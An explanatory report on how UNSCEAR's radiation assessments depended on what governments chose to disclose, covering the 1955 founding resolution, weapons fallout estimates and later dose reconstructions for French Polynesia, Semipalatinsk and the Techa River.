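# How international radiation assessment depended on what governments disclosed

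## How UNSCEAR was set up to receive evidence from governments

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR, or the Committee) assesses how much ionizing radiation people receive and how it affects their health. The UN General Assembly created it on 3 December 1955, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were all testing nuclear weapons in the open air. Its members are states, which appoint scientists to represent them. The Committee reviews data and research and publishes estimates that other bodies use when they write safety standards, but it does not regulate anything itself. UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2018) describes the mandate as broad assessments of the sources of radiation and of its effects on health and the environment. In 2006 the UN Information Service counted more than 50 national organizations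 involved in the work, with a small secretariat in Vienna.

The Committee has no inspectors and cannot order a government to send it anything, so its information about a release inside a country has come mostly from that country. For most of the Cold War, this left a large gap in what it knew. At the Mayak plutonium complex in the Southern Urals, the Soviet Union contaminated the Techa River from 1949, and a tank of nuclear waste exploded in 1957. The Soviet government hid these events until 1989. The Committee's history is also relevant to the expert panels that now assess artificial intelligence for governments, because they too take evidence from the companies and states they write about.

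### Radioactivity and dose

An unstable atom eventually decays and gives off radiation. The radiation is ionizing if it has enough energy to knock electrons out of the atoms it hits, which is how it damages living cells. One becquerel (Bq) is one decay per second. Large accidents release petabecquerels (PBq), each equal to 10^15 decays per second.

Becquerels measure a material's radioactivity, but the harm depends on where the material goes and how much of its energy people absorb. Dose measures that absorbed energy. One gray (Gy) is one joule per kilogram of tissue. The sievert (Sv) weights this energy for biological effect, because an alpha particle does more damage than a gamma ray that deposits the same energy. Collective dose is the sum of the doses of everyone in a population, measured in man-sieverts (man Sv).

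Suppose a plant lets waste into a river. A thousand villagers just downstream receive 10 millisieverts each, and 100,000 people in a town further on receive 0.1 millisieverts each:

- villages: 1,000 × 0.01 Sv = 10 man Sv
- town: 100,000 × 0.0001 Sv = 10 man Sv

The collective dose is 20 man Sv. If the government sends measurements only from the town, the recorded total falls by half, and the highest recorded individual dose falls by a factor of a hundred.

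At the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 777th Meeting* (1955), Percy Spender of Australia set out how much radiation a person absorbs over thirty years. He used the roentgen, an older unit that measures the ionization X-rays or gamma rays cause in air; one roentgen gives soft tissue a dose of about 0.01 Gy. Cosmic rays gave about 1.5 roentgens at sea level and 3 at a few thousand feet, soil and rocks between zero and about 3, and potassium in the body about 1. At sea level, these natural sources add up to between 2.5 and 5.5 roentgens. Medicine added perhaps 0.5 in a country with good health services. Reactors and weapons seemed to Spender to have added only slightly to the total, but he thought a hundred years might pass before anyone could assess the genetic effects. He wanted measurements from as many parts of the world as possible, so that later generations would have a baseline.

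### What resolution 913 (X) provided

Public alarm had put the subject on the agenda. In March 1954 fallout from an American thermonuclear test at Bikini had reached a Japanese fishing boat and sickened its crew, one of whom died. India and the United States each asked the Assembly to take up the effects of radiation. India had been calling for the tests to stop, while the United States claimed in its memorandum that properly safeguarded tests posed no threat to health. Eight governments, including the United States, Britain and Australia, sponsored a draft resolution, and the Assembly's First Committee, which handles political questions, debated it in early November.

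In the preamble to the resulting resolution, 913 (X), the Assembly declared that all available scientific data on radiation effects should have the widest distribution, and that the peoples of the world should know more about these effects. In paragraph 1 it named fifteen states as members of the committee. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia came from the Eastern bloc, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina from Latin America, and India, Japan and Egypt from Asia and Africa. The other seven were the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, Sweden and Belgium. Each member state was to designate one scientist, with alternates and consultants.

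Paragraph 2 contains the working instructions. The Assembly asked the Committee:

- (a) to receive and assemble information from states that belonged to the UN or to one of its specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization. The information was of two sorts: reports on levels of radiation and radioactivity in the environment, and reports on research into radiation effects by national scientific bodies or government authorities;
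- (b) to recommend uniform standards for collecting samples, for instruments and for counting radiation;
- (c) to compile the reports on levels;
- (d) to review and collate the research reports, and judge how useful each one was for its purposes;
- (e) to report on progress every year and, by 1 July 1958, to produce a summary, with indications of research that needed further study;
- (f) to pass documents and evaluations to the Secretary-General, for publication and for distribution to the same circle of states.

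In the remaining paragraphs, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide a secretary and other help (3). It called on "all concerned" to make their studies and data available (4) and asked the specialized agencies to co-ordinate their work with the Committee (5). It also invited Japan, which was not yet a UN member, to nominate a scientist (6), and sent the Committee the records of the debate (7).

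Every task in paragraph 2 is either clerical work or review. The Committee could not visit a site or demand a report, and it had no instruments of its own. A United Nations paper of 1958 summarized the mandate as a comparative study of the information received. A second limit was that the Assembly told the Committee to judge the research reports but only to compile the measurements. Yet environmental measurements are exactly what a government with a leaking plant would want to withhold or distort. Uniform methods under (b) would make the results of honest laboratories comparable, but they would not make a laboratory disclose its results.

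According to the UN General Assembly's *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955), Carlos Romulo of the Philippines had suggested that the UN set up a radiation monitoring service, with posts wherever national data left gaps. He did not formally propose it, "in the interests of harmony", but hoped the scientists might recommend such a service if they found gaps in what governments sent. He also asked the testing powers to invite the Committee to watch a test explosion on a reciprocal basis. The resolution did not include the monitoring service or the invitation.

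A small dispute over expenses shows that the sponsors saw the members as government representatives. The Assembly's budget committee had agreed that the UN should pay the scientists' travel and living costs, which officials put at $43,000. The United States and Britain objected. The United States argued that UN money might create the impression that the scientists served in a personal capacity or as advisers to the Secretary-General, when they represented governments on a governmental body. The scientists who would review the national reports therefore answered to their own governments.

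### The debate over sources

V. K. Krishna Menon of India argued against clause 2(a) at the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955). He said that a scheme for collecting information on radiation had to work worldwide, and that the draft would stop members from even looking at information from anyone but member states. He thought such restrictions were as out of place here as in meteorology or the control of epidemics. Two days earlier he had told General Assembly delegates that it did not matter whether documents came from states in the strict sense or from "territories" or "countries". India proposed deleting the reference to membership. By the time the draft reached the plenary, India's wording for 2(a) had become simply information "furnished to it", and a matching change to 2(f) would have removed the limit on who received the results.

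The Soviet delegate, Vasili Kuznetsov, also wanted those words removed. He argued that radiation did not stop at frontiers, so scientists from all countries should study it, whether or not their governments belonged to the UN. He was thinking particularly of the People's Republic of China, which had no seat at the UN. Without it, he said, the Committee would lack both the experience of Chinese scientists and any data from a vast area of the world. He proposed China and Romania as members. He also wanted the Assembly to take a stand on ending nuclear tests, which he called the chief source of radioactivity. He said that comparing their radiation with that from peaceful uses was like comparing a hurricane with a fan.

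Pierson Dixon replied for Britain that everyone wanted a wide inquiry, but that a United Nations inquiry had to respect the Organization's decisions about who represented member states. James Wadsworth of the United States told the UN General Assembly plenary more bluntly that the Indian amendments reopened political issues the Assembly had settled. Both men were talking about China without naming it. Menon insisted that India had no such motive and was not asking for the admission of anybody, and his text supports him, since it dealt with documents, not representation. But the Soviet speeches had linked the two questions, which made it easier for the sponsors to treat them as one.

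Britain also opposed an Indian proposal that the Committee should evaluate the reports collectively. Dixon argued that it was extraordinarily difficult to get a consensus among the geneticists of one country, let alone eleven, and that the first task was to gather the facts. He thought the Committee could still judge, on strictly scientific grounds, how useful each report was. His argument was fair for genetics in 1955, when experts disagreed about what low doses did to later generations, but weaker for measurements. Fifteen delegations could have compared strontium readings without agreeing on mutation rates, and comparison is the main way to notice that one country's numbers look odd.

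The Indian amendments on sources had already failed in the First Committee. On 3 December the plenary also rejected them, voting 28 to 21 against the change to paragraph 2(a), with 8 abstentions, and 30 to 22 against the change to paragraph 2(f), with 7 abstentions. It then adopted the resolution without a vote.

| Amendment | Proposed by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accept information from any source | India, with Soviet support | Rejected |
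| Distribute results without a membership limit | India, with Soviet support | Rejected |
| Evaluate the reports collectively | India | Not in the final text |
| Make the yearly report unconditional, by deleting "if appropriate" | India | Accepted by the sponsors |
| Send the Committee the records of the debate | India | Accepted by the sponsors |
| Add Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico, for fifteen members instead of eleven | Twenty Latin American states | In the final text |
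| Add China and Romania as members | Soviet Union | Not in the final text |
| Cover protection against radiation and treatment of radiation sickness | Soviet Union | Not in the final text |

Indonesia and Syria proposed a further amendment that addressed the test explosions themselves. It was defeated in a roll-call vote by 36 to 16, with 7 abstentions, according to a correction to the First Committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *Effects of Atomic Radiation* (1955).

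Read literally, India's wording, "furnished to it", would have let the Committee receive a paper from a university, an exile or a foreign observer about events inside a member state. Letting in China alone would not have addressed the concealment in the Urals, because the states that hid the most were already members. It is unclear whether a body of government representatives would have accepted such a paper, and Menon never offered this as an example. Under the narrower text, the scientists could and did read the published literature, but they had no formal channel for unpublished evidence that a government did not want to send.

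The speeches left out some of the reasons for this design. Fallout samples are useful to intelligence services because the mix of radionuclides in the debris shows that someone has tested a bomb, and something of how they built it. The United States had worked on secret detection of Soviet tests since the 1940s, and shared parts of that work with Britain and Canada. A UN service with its own samplers would have given every member similar information about American and British tests as well as Soviet ones. The design also helped the Western testing powers in disarmament diplomacy, because a committee that would collect papers until the middle of 1958 let them respond to public alarm without having to stop testing. It is hard to say how much each motive mattered in London or Washington. A committee that relied on what governments sent also suited Moscow. None of Kuznetsov's amendments would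 have let anyone check what a state sent, so he could call for co-operation among all states even though Mayak had begun discharging waste into the Techa six years earlier.

### From a submission to an annex

British ministers expected from the outset that the Committee would work from national reports. In July 1955, before the Committee existed, a minister told Parliament that the Medical Research Council was preparing a report on the medical aspects of nuclear radiation and that any UN study could have it (Hansard, 1955). That autumn the foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, hoped that a qualified committee would receive, evaluate, collate and disseminate "national reports" (Hansard, *Nuclear radiation*).

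The secretariat in New York numbered each report it received in a series beginning G/R and circulated it to the delegations. Document G/R.7 is an example of a good submission, because readers could follow and dispute each step from the samples to the dose. It summarized daily fallout samples up to the end of September 1955 from 26 stations in the United States and 62 elsewhere. The stations used gummed film, a sticky sheet that catches falling dust, and the laboratory calibrated the film against collection in high-walled pots. From the samples, the analysts calculated how much fission product had settled on the ground, the gamma dose it would deliver and the deposit of strontium-90, a radionuclide that lodges in bone. They then compared the results with other findings, including strontium in soil and milk.

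Agencies as well as states sent papers. The World Health Organization sent work on estimating mutation damage, and the World Meteorological Organization advised on where to put samplers. The Committee could also ask outside experts for help, and it got the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body that recommends dose limits, to study how to record patients' X-ray exposure. By November 1957 the numbering of submitted reports had passed 130. UNSCEAR's *List of reports submitted to the Committee* (1958) takes up pages 205 to 226 of the first full report.

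National scientists then sorted the documents by subject and worked with the secretariat on technical annexes, which set out the data and reasoning for each broad topic. A shorter main text drew on the annexes. Often the same people helped produce the data and assess them. Merril Eisenbud, who ran the American laboratory behind the gummed-film network, took part in the Committee's sessions alongside the American representative, the pathologist Shields Warren. His presence was useful because nobody knew the weaknesses of the gummed-film method better. But this overlap also meant that a delegation could explain its government's data, or explain them away, and colleagues from other countries could question it only on what it had disclosed.

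The Committee sent its report to the Secretary-General on 13 June 1958. The United Nations distributed it on 10 August, together with a working paper on how to compute doses and effects from fallout. The Soviet Union and India each wanted the report to include a statement on nuclear testing, and the Committee settled on printing their proposals as footnotes.

Governments kept UNSCEAR's design after it finished its first report. Warren advised the Secretary-General that a broad charter was desirable but that future work should be deliberative rather than operational, which ruled out anything like Romulo's monitoring posts. When the First Committee returned to the subject in December 1958, the sponsors of a new resolution told the UN General Assembly delegates that the terms of reference did not need restating because resolution 913 (X) defined them very comprehensively.

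### Silence, partial reporting and false reporting

A system of this kind can fail in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A state could send nothing. The Committee would notice this if it already knew there was something to report, such as a test explosion that other countries had detected. It would not notice a missing report on a radioactive river if nobody outside the country knew about the source. States also had innocent reasons for sending nothing. Spender had warned that some could not obtain the special measuring equipment, and Romulo that many were still in the earliest stages of atomic development. Pride could matter too. American advisers wanted data on naturally radioactive districts in India and Brazil, where millions of people lived, but expected both countries to resent it if the United States pushed to help collect the data. Warren thought it better to train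 local scientists. From New York, it was hard to tell whether a country lacked a radiation counter or was keeping a secret. In 1959 a group of delegations pressing for more and better data conceded in the UN General Assembly that only the widest co-operation of member states and international organizations could fill the gaps. They offered the Assembly's authority in support, but this amounted to more urging.

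Partial reporting is harder to deal with because every number in the submission may be true. In the river example, the government that reports the town and omits the villages can defend each sample, and a reviewer who checks the laboratory work will find nothing wrong. The error is in the choice of what to measure or send. To find it, the reviewer needs a full list of the sites, years, groups of people and radionuclides that the submission could have covered, and only the state has that list.

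False reporting means sending numbers that the sender knows are wrong. It carries the most risk for the sender, because false data have to agree with physics and with everybody else's data. Radionuclides decay at fixed rates, so the ratios in an invented series can reveal that it is false, and fallout that drifts over a border can be detected in the neighbour's samples. But that check depends on measurements made without the help of the state responsible, and for waste that stays in one country's soil and rivers, there may be no neighbour's sample to compare. In that position, a government seldom needed to invent data, because reporting nothing was easier and broke no rule under resolution 913 (X).

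## Weapons fallout: what could be measured abroad and what could not

Nuclear explosions in the open air spread some fallout to every country, so the Committee could estimate how much the world had received even though the testing states kept many of their weapons' yields secret for decades. It could not estimate the doses of people living just downwind of the test sites in this way, because much of their dose came from debris that fell within a few days, and often only the testing state had measured it.

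### How strontium-90 spread

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it leaves two lighter nuclei, which are usually radioactive. A few per cent of fissions produce strontium-90, which has a half-life of nearly 29 years, meaning that half of any amount decays in that time. The fireball of a large bomb lifts the debris into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out. According to Annex C of the Committee's 2000 report, *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, debris stays in the lower stratosphere for an average of 3 to 12 months in polar regions and 8 to 24 months near the equator. By the time it comes down, winds have carried it around the hemisphere.

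Only 2 or 3 per cent of the strontium-90 in fallout decays before it lands. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so almost all of what enters the stratosphere decays before it reaches the ground. In the Committee's model, about 90 per cent of the strontium-90 that landed came from the stratosphere, but less than 5 per cent of the iodine-131 did. A laboratory thousands of kilometres from any test site could therefore measure the strontium from a foreign bomb years later. The iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland, fell within days or weeks along the path of the lower winds.

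Strontium behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk, and from milk into bone. The Committee estimated how much reached people's food with a formula:

C(i) = b₁F(i) + b₂F(i−1) + b₃ Σ e^(−λn) F(i−n), summed over n = 1, 2, 3 …

C(i) is the concentration in food in year i, and F(i) is the amount of fallout that landed per square metre that year. The b₁ term mostly covers fallout that lands directly on crops and pasture. The b₂ term covers the previous year's fallout, which people eat in stored food or which plants take up from the surface. The b₃ term covers what roots draw from the older deposit, which shrinks at rate λ as it decays or washes away. Scientists found the three coefficients by fitting the formula to years of measurements of fallout and diet, so they did not need to know who had exploded which bomb.

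### The sampling networks

The American Health and Safety Laboratory ran the first stations, using gummed film, from 1952 to 1959, eventually at more than a hundred sites in many countries. The film caught a mixture of fission products, so analysts had to calculate the strontium from the total. Later networks collected rain, which let analysts measure the strontium directly. The American laboratory ran one and Britain's Harwell Laboratory ran another, with very similar results. The US Naval Research Laboratory also sampled air at ground level from 1957 to 1962, and the Health and Safety Laboratory's successor continued until 1983, after which there was too little strontium to detect.

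These networks belonged to the United States and Britain, both of which tested weapons themselves. The networks were independent of the Soviet, French and Chinese governments, but not of the American and British ones. There were still two checks on the results. Two organizations got similar answers, and any country with a competent chemistry laboratory could test its own soil or milk.

To get a world total, scientists averaged the strontium deposits within each band of latitude, multiplied each average by the band's area and added the results. For the years before 1958, they used measurements of the strontium that had already built up. The total was 604 PBq.

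### Checking the yields against the strontium

By 2000 the Committee could compare this total with what governments had disclosed, because the United States, the former Soviet Union, Britain and France had published lists of their atmospheric tests, with the date, place and explosive yield of each. Yields are in megatonnes (Mt), the energy of a million tonnes of TNT. The fission yield is the part of that energy that comes from splitting nuclei. Only this part matters here, because fusion, which supplies much of the energy of a hydrogen bomb, makes no strontium.

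The calculation from the ground runs as follows:

- One megatonne of fission is 1.45 × 10^26 fissions. About 3.5 per cent of these produce strontium-90, which gives 3.9 PBq.
- 604 PBq ÷ 3.9 PBq per Mt ≈ 155 Mt of widely dispersed fission yield.

The calculation from the lists of tests starts at the other end:

- The fission yield of all atmospheric tests was 189 Mt.
- About 29 Mt of this came down locally and regionally.
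- 189 − 29 = 160 Mt of widely dispersed fission yield.

The results differ by about 3 per cent, and correcting the first figure for strontium that decayed in the air removes most of the gap. Earlier yield estimates had fitted much worse, at 189 Mt against the measured 155 Mt. (The new total before subtracting local fallout is also 189 Mt, by coincidence.) So the soil and rain samples had given a more accurate figure than the earlier yield estimates.

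The agreement within 3 per cent is partly luck, because governments had mostly published total yields and the Committee had to assume the fission share of many tests. Unless it had other information, it counted tests below 0.1 Mt as all fission. It assumed 67 per cent for tests between 0.1 and 0.5 Mt, about 50 per cent up to 5 Mt and 33 per cent for larger ones. It then adjusted the American figures to match the total fission yields that the United States had reported for 1952, 1954 and 1958. For the largest test, the Soviet explosion of 50 Mt in 1961, it had a reported fission share of only 3 per cent. The Committee called its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary" and wanted more information, particularly about the Soviet tests.

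Still, the check is good at finding large omissions but useless for small ones. Unreported tests with 20 Mt of dispersed fission yield would have left an extra 78 PBq of strontium on the ground, 13 per cent of the world total. The 4-kilotonne bomb that France exploded in July 1974 contaminated Tahiti but produced only about 0.016 PBq, less than 0.003 per cent of the total.

The Committee's estimate of the global dose did not rise with the official count of tests. Its 1993 report raised the number of atmospheric tests from 423 to 520, an increase of 23 per cent, and by 2000 the number was 543. The Committee held that its earlier global assessments were still valid despite the 120 added tests. Its estimate of the average dose per person, added up over all future years, fell slightly from 3.7 millisieverts (mSv) in 1993 to 3.5 mSv in 2000, partly because of changes in the dose model.

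The Committee had based the dose on strontium in the environment, which already included the debris of every test, listed or not. A few large tests, those above 1 Mt, produced over 90 per cent of the fission yield, and the estimated total yield fell while the number of tests counted rose.

The dates and yields in the lists still allowed the Committee to model short-lived radionuclides that nobody had measured properly at the time, and to estimate the dose in each year instead of one total. The estimated world average annual dose peaked at 0.11 mSv in 1963. The Committee could also work out how much of the strontium came from each country's tests. In the northern hemisphere, American tests contributed most before 1958, Soviet tests from 1959 to 1967, and Chinese tests from 1968 to 1988.

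### Measuring Chinese tests from the stratosphere

The Committee cited other states' published lists but none from China. China carried out 22 atmospheric tests at Lop Nor, in the west of the country, between 1964 and 1980. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped atmospheric testing by then, and the Chinese explosions were far enough apart in time for scientists to separate their debris.

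Foreign scientists regularly sampled the stratosphere throughout this period and could estimate from the samples how much strontium-90 and zirconium-95 it held. Dividing the rise after a test by the amount that a megatonne of fission produces gave the fission yield in megatonnes. For strontium-90, a rise of 3.9 PBq would mean one megatonne. Zirconium-95 was useful because its half-life is about two months, so little remained from older tests to confuse the result. The method would not have worked in 1962, when the superpowers were exploding bombs so often that the clouds from different tests mixed.

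The strontium and zirconium estimates sometimes disagreed, but the Committee preferred them to its assumed percentages. As a result, it had more direct evidence on China's fission yields than on the Soviet Union's, even though China had disclosed very little and the Soviet Union had published a list.

### Doses near the test sites

When a bomb explodes near the ground, much of the debris never reaches the stratosphere. The Committee assumed that half of the strontium, caesium and iodine from surface tests fell locally or regionally. For elements that condense at high temperatures, such as zirconium, it assumed that half fell close to the site and another quarter within a few thousand kilometres.

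The people under this fallout were too few to add much to the world's collective dose, but some of them received thousands of times the global average. To reconstruct their doses, a scientist needs to know how strong the radiation was in the first hours, where it rained, and what people ate and drank. Radioactive iodine decays within a few months, so a scientist who samples the soil ten years later can find caesium and plutonium but has to infer the iodine from other evidence.

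Good records allowed scientists to estimate the doses received by people living near the Nevada test site. Ground crews had measured gamma radiation after the tests. By the late 1970s, hundreds of people were claiming damages for illnesses they blamed on fallout, and in 1979 the US Department of Energy started a project to collect the documents, open them to the public and recalculate the doses. *Estimation of Doses*, by Bouville, Anspaugh and colleagues, describes the resulting database of 1,910 records, which covers 74 explosions and 353 places within about 300 km of the site. Scientists used survey-meter readings and film badges to estimate that 180,000 local residents received an average of 2.8 mSv, with the highest doses between 60 and 90 mSv.

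The National Cancer Institute also reused the old gummed-film data in a separate nationwide study, to estimate how much iodine-131 had fallen in each of about 3,100 counties. According to Bouville and colleagues, analysts used film from the 40 to 95 American stations that had operated at any one time between 1951 and 1958. They calculated the daily iodine deposit at each station and used rainfall records to estimate deposits between stations. This was possible because the United States had stations across its territory and had kept the data.

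The Committee had several conflicting documents on the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. One source attributed 85 per cent of the collective dose to only four tests, starting with the first Soviet bomb on 29 August 1949. The most recent publication gave individual doses of 0.04 to 2.4 Sv, depending on the district, and a collective dose of 3,000 to 4,000 man Sv for ten districts. Another group estimated a collective dose of 42,000 man Sv for 1.9 million people in the Altai region, across the Russian border and about 200 km from the site. That is an average of 22 mSv per person, but the estimate for one district after the 1949 test was about 2 Sv.

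The Altai results differed markedly depending on whether scientists started from measurements or from a model, and the Committee advised caution about both regions. It suggested checking the figures against caesium-137 in the ground. This would help because caesium-137 lasts about as long as strontium-90, but it would not give the iodine dose to a child's thyroid. Estimates of that dose were as high as 8 Gy for one settlement in Kazakhstan, and the Committee called the thyroid estimates quite uncertain.

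Less information was available on Lop Nor. Chinese teams had followed the clouds with balloons and measured radiation from aircraft and on the ground. They estimated external doses of 0.02 to 0.11 mSv for towns 400 to 800 km away, in Gansu Province. A later survey of soil in the north-west of the province put the dose from caesium-137 alone at 1.5 to 10 mSv. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the soil figure adds up the dose over many years and the soil would also contain fallout from other countries' tests. The gap is still large, and the Committee printed both ranges without reconciling them.

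France exploded four bombs at ground level near Reggane, Algeria, in 1960 and 1961. The Committee had no information on local exposures. Strontium from those tests is part of the 604 PBq, but nobody could calculate the dose in a particular oasis from that total.

### French Polynesia

France moved its atmospheric tests to the Pacific atolls of Moruroa and Fangataufa, where it exploded 41 bombs between 1966 and 1974. According to the *Commission d'information auprès des anciens sites d'expérimentations nucléaires* (2022), France has sent UNSCEAR a monitoring report on radioactivity in Polynesia every year since 1966, but the report leaves out the two test atolls, which the defence ministry monitors separately.

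For its 2000 report, the Committee relied on work by French scientists, who had identified five tests after which fallout reached inhabited islands more directly. They estimated that the most exposed people received 1 to 5 mSv in the year after each test, and that the collective dose from all local exposures was 70 man Sv. The Committee reported that most of the dose came from radioactivity on the ground. It thought food mattered less, since Tahiti produced only about a fifth of its own milk and people drank little of it.

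The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which had designed the bombs, published new estimates in 2006. It now counted six tests with significant fallout and put the highest dose at 10 mSv, for a small child in the Gambier Islands in 1966. This was double the previous French maximum, and no outsider had yet seen the original records.

In 2013 France declassified many reports from the two military services that had monitored radiation during the tests. Sébastien Philippe, a Princeton physicist, studied them with the investigative newsroom Disclose (2021), which put the collection at about 2,000 documents. In *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*, Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed (2022) compared the CEA's inputs with more than 200 of the original documents and corrected the inputs that did not match.

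Most of the argument is about the test called Centaure, on 17 July 1974. The top of the cloud rose to 5,200 metres instead of the expected 8,500, and lower winds took it to Tahiti in two days, where it met heavy rain. Philippe and colleagues made three main changes to the CEA's calculation for the area around Papeete, the capital, where about 80,000 people lived:

- **Ground deposit.** The CEA had used the deposit at the Mahina monitoring station on 19 July only, 2.5 million Bq per square metre. The total over the following days was 3.4 million, which raises the dose from air and ground by a factor of 1.36.
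- **Papeete's share.** The CEA had assumed that Papeete received 0.13 times as much as Mahina. The original 1974 map had values up to 0.3, but later official copies stopped at 0.2. Soil away from the roads could be 30 per cent higher again, so the upper bound becomes 0.39, three times the CEA's value.
- **Vegetables.** There were no measurements from the Papeete market for July 1974, so the CEA had used those from Paea, the least contaminated market on the island. Vegetables could equally have come from Hitiaa, where contamination was highest. This raises the dose from vegetables by a factor of 2.73.

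The corrections for deposit and location multiply to 4.08. Philippe and colleagues then added a margin for measurement error at Mahina. Their upper bounds for Papeete, in mSv, compare with the 2006 estimates like this:

| Source of dose | Adult, CEA 2006 | Adult, revised | Child of 1–2, CEA 2006 | Child of 1–2, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing in particles | 0.046 | 0.280 | 0.050 | 0.304 |
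| Radiation from the cloud | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Radiation from the ground | 0.053 | 0.335 | 0.053 | 0.335 |
| Food and drink | 0.352 | 0.612 | 1.086 | 1.686 |
| Total | 0.45 | 1.24 | 1.19 | 2.34 |

The adult total affects eligibility for compensation under French law. People who lived in Polynesia during the tests and later developed one of 23 listed cancers can claim unless the state shows that they cannot have received 1 mSv in any year. A claimant who was an adult in Papeete would therefore be refused on an estimate of 0.45 mSv but accepted on one of 1.24 mSv. Philippe and colleagues used a computer model of the cloud to extend the analysis to unmonitored islands, and concluded that about 110,000 people, 90 per cent of the population, could have received more than 1 mSv. For the five earlier tests, they found that the official maximum was too low by factors of 1.5 to 10.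 The largest and least certain correction was for a test with few measurements.

Collective dose has to be calculated from average doses, so the 110 man Sv obtained by multiplying 110,000 people by the upper bound of 1 mSv is not comparable with the Committee's 70 man Sv. An upper bound is a dose that a person could have received, and very few people would have been at the upper bound for every source of dose at once.

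*Evaluation de l'exposition radiologique des populations tahitiennes aux retombées atmosphériques* (2025), a third reconstruction, published by France's nuclear safety and radiation protection authority, ASNR, estimates average doses. ASNR's predecessor, IRSN, had done the preliminary work in 2021 and shown it to the compensation committee in 2022, but wrote a full report only after a parliamentary inquiry heard about it in 2024. The scientists put the old measurements into a model of how radionuclides move through air, soil, plants and animals, and adjusted the model until its results matched the milk and vegetable samples. For the first year after Centaure, they estimated average doses from 0.4 mSv, for teenagers and adults in Taravao, to 5.6 mSv, for children of one or two in Hitiaa. Estimated thyroid doses ranged from 3 to 59 mSv.

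ASNR advised readers to trust only the orders of magnitude, and found that its results, the CEA's and Philippe's were of the same order. This agreement only partly vindicates the CEA, because typical doses of around a millisievert are compatible with upper bounds two or three times higher, and the compensation rule depends on the upper bound.

The averages suggest that the Committee's 70 man Sv was of the right order of magnitude. Even at the lowest average of 0.4 mSv, the about 87,500 people on Tahiti would have received 35 man Sv from Centaure alone. The true figure for all the tests could well be above 70 man Sv, but it is probably less than ten times that. Other parts of the Committee's account have held up less well. It gave the population of Tahiti in 1974 as 184,000, more than twice the number that Philippe and colleagues took from the censuses. Both later reconstructions, as well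 as the CEA's own, found that food contributed a large part of the dose, chiefly through iodine-131 in vegetables and milk.

In March 2025, Jérôme Demoment, director of the CEA's military division, defended its work under oath before an inquiry by the lower house of the French parliament. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 19* (2025), he testified that the CEA had re-examined its 2006 calculations in 2021 and found them sound. He said that the maximum dose was about 10 mSv and that most people had received far less than 5 mSv, the public limit at the time. He also said that the International Atomic Energy Agency had validated the method and that all the data behind the estimates were now public.

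The point about validation is weak. AIEA's *Rapport sur l'examen par des experts internationaux de l'exposition du public* records that the French government asked for an independent study in 2009, but Philippe and colleagues quote the reviewers as saying they had assumed all the French data and calculations to be correct. The claim about public data is stronger than it would have been before 2013, since outsiders have now found and corrected specific inputs. But the public data were still incomplete in 2022, when Philippe and colleagues could not fully check two of the six tests because key documents were still closed.

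Members of the inquiry also asked why nobody had warned the people of Tahiti, even though the cloud took two days to arrive. Demoment replied that officials had estimated the likely doses, found them below the accident thresholds of the time, and decided that an announcement might cause panic.

He said that by 2024 experts had examined 12,799 documents in the defence ministry's historical archives and withheld 194. The division had released 380 documents from its own archives, but it keeps most of those archives closed because its weapons designers still use them. He said the full source term, the exact composition of the cloud just after the explosion, must never be released. The cloud contains about a thousand radionuclides, and an expert could work out the bomb's materials and layout from them.

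The CEA, which designed the bomb, has published the proportions of a few dozen important radionuclides at the time the cloud reached inhabited islands. It calculated these proportions from theory. Most instruments on Tahiti in 1974 had recorded only total radioactivity, so fifty years after the test ASNR, the French state's safety authority, still had to rely on the CEA's figures for which radionuclides had fallen on the island.

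## Releases kept secret at plutonium plants, 1949 to 1967

A reactor makes plutonium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Chemists then dissolve the used fuel in acid and extract the plutonium, leaving nearly all the fission products in the liquid. Debris from a bomb test could reach a rain collector on another continent, but most of the radioactive waste in a river settles within a few tens of kilometres. Mayak released about 12 PBq of strontium-90 into the Techa River, 2 per cent of what all atmospheric bomb tests spread over the world, and no foreign fallout station could have detected it.

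### The Techa River, 1949 to 1956

Mayak's first reactor started in June 1948, and its chemical plant produced the first plutonium concentrate in February 1949. The designers had not found a workable way to treat the waste. *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia* (Kosenko, 2010), a physician's account of the people she treated, describes a temporary plan to keep the most radioactive waste in tanks and put at most 10 curies (0.37 terabecquerels) a day of weaker waste into the Techa River. By 1950 the government in Moscow was demanding far more plutonium, the tanks were overflowing, and the operators released the excess waste into the river.

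The discharge point had no flow meters, and managers gave secrecy as the reason. All the totals are therefore later estimates. Ostroumova, Preston and colleagues (2008), in *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*, put the total at 76 million cubic metres and 102 PBq, with about 95 per cent of the activity released from March 1950 to November 1951. Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, put 98 per cent between December 1949 and November 1951. The first of these estimates gives a daily average:

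- 95 per cent of 102 PBq ≈ 97 PBq, over about 610 days
- 97 PBq ÷ 610 days ≈ 0.16 PBq a day, or about 430 times the planned limit

Kosenko gives the same daily average and adds that unofficial releases reached 100,000 curies (3.7 PBq) a day. There cannot have been many such days, because 26 of them would account for the whole 97 PBq.

More than half of the activity came from ruthenium and rare-earth elements such as cerium, most of which decayed within a few years. The longer-lived caesium-137 contributed 13 PBq, slightly more than the strontium-90. Caesium spreads through the body's soft tissues, while strontium collects in bone.

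About 27,000 or 28,000 people lived in some forty villages along the Techa River, and most had no well. They drank the river water, cooked and washed with it, watered their gardens with it and ate fish from the river. Their cattle grazed on the flood plain, which put radionuclides into the milk. Drinking water was the main source of internal dose, according to *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*. Gamma rays from the silt and the banks also gave an external dose. The exposed population was about 124,000, including people along the rivers downstream of the Techa, where the contamination was more dilute.

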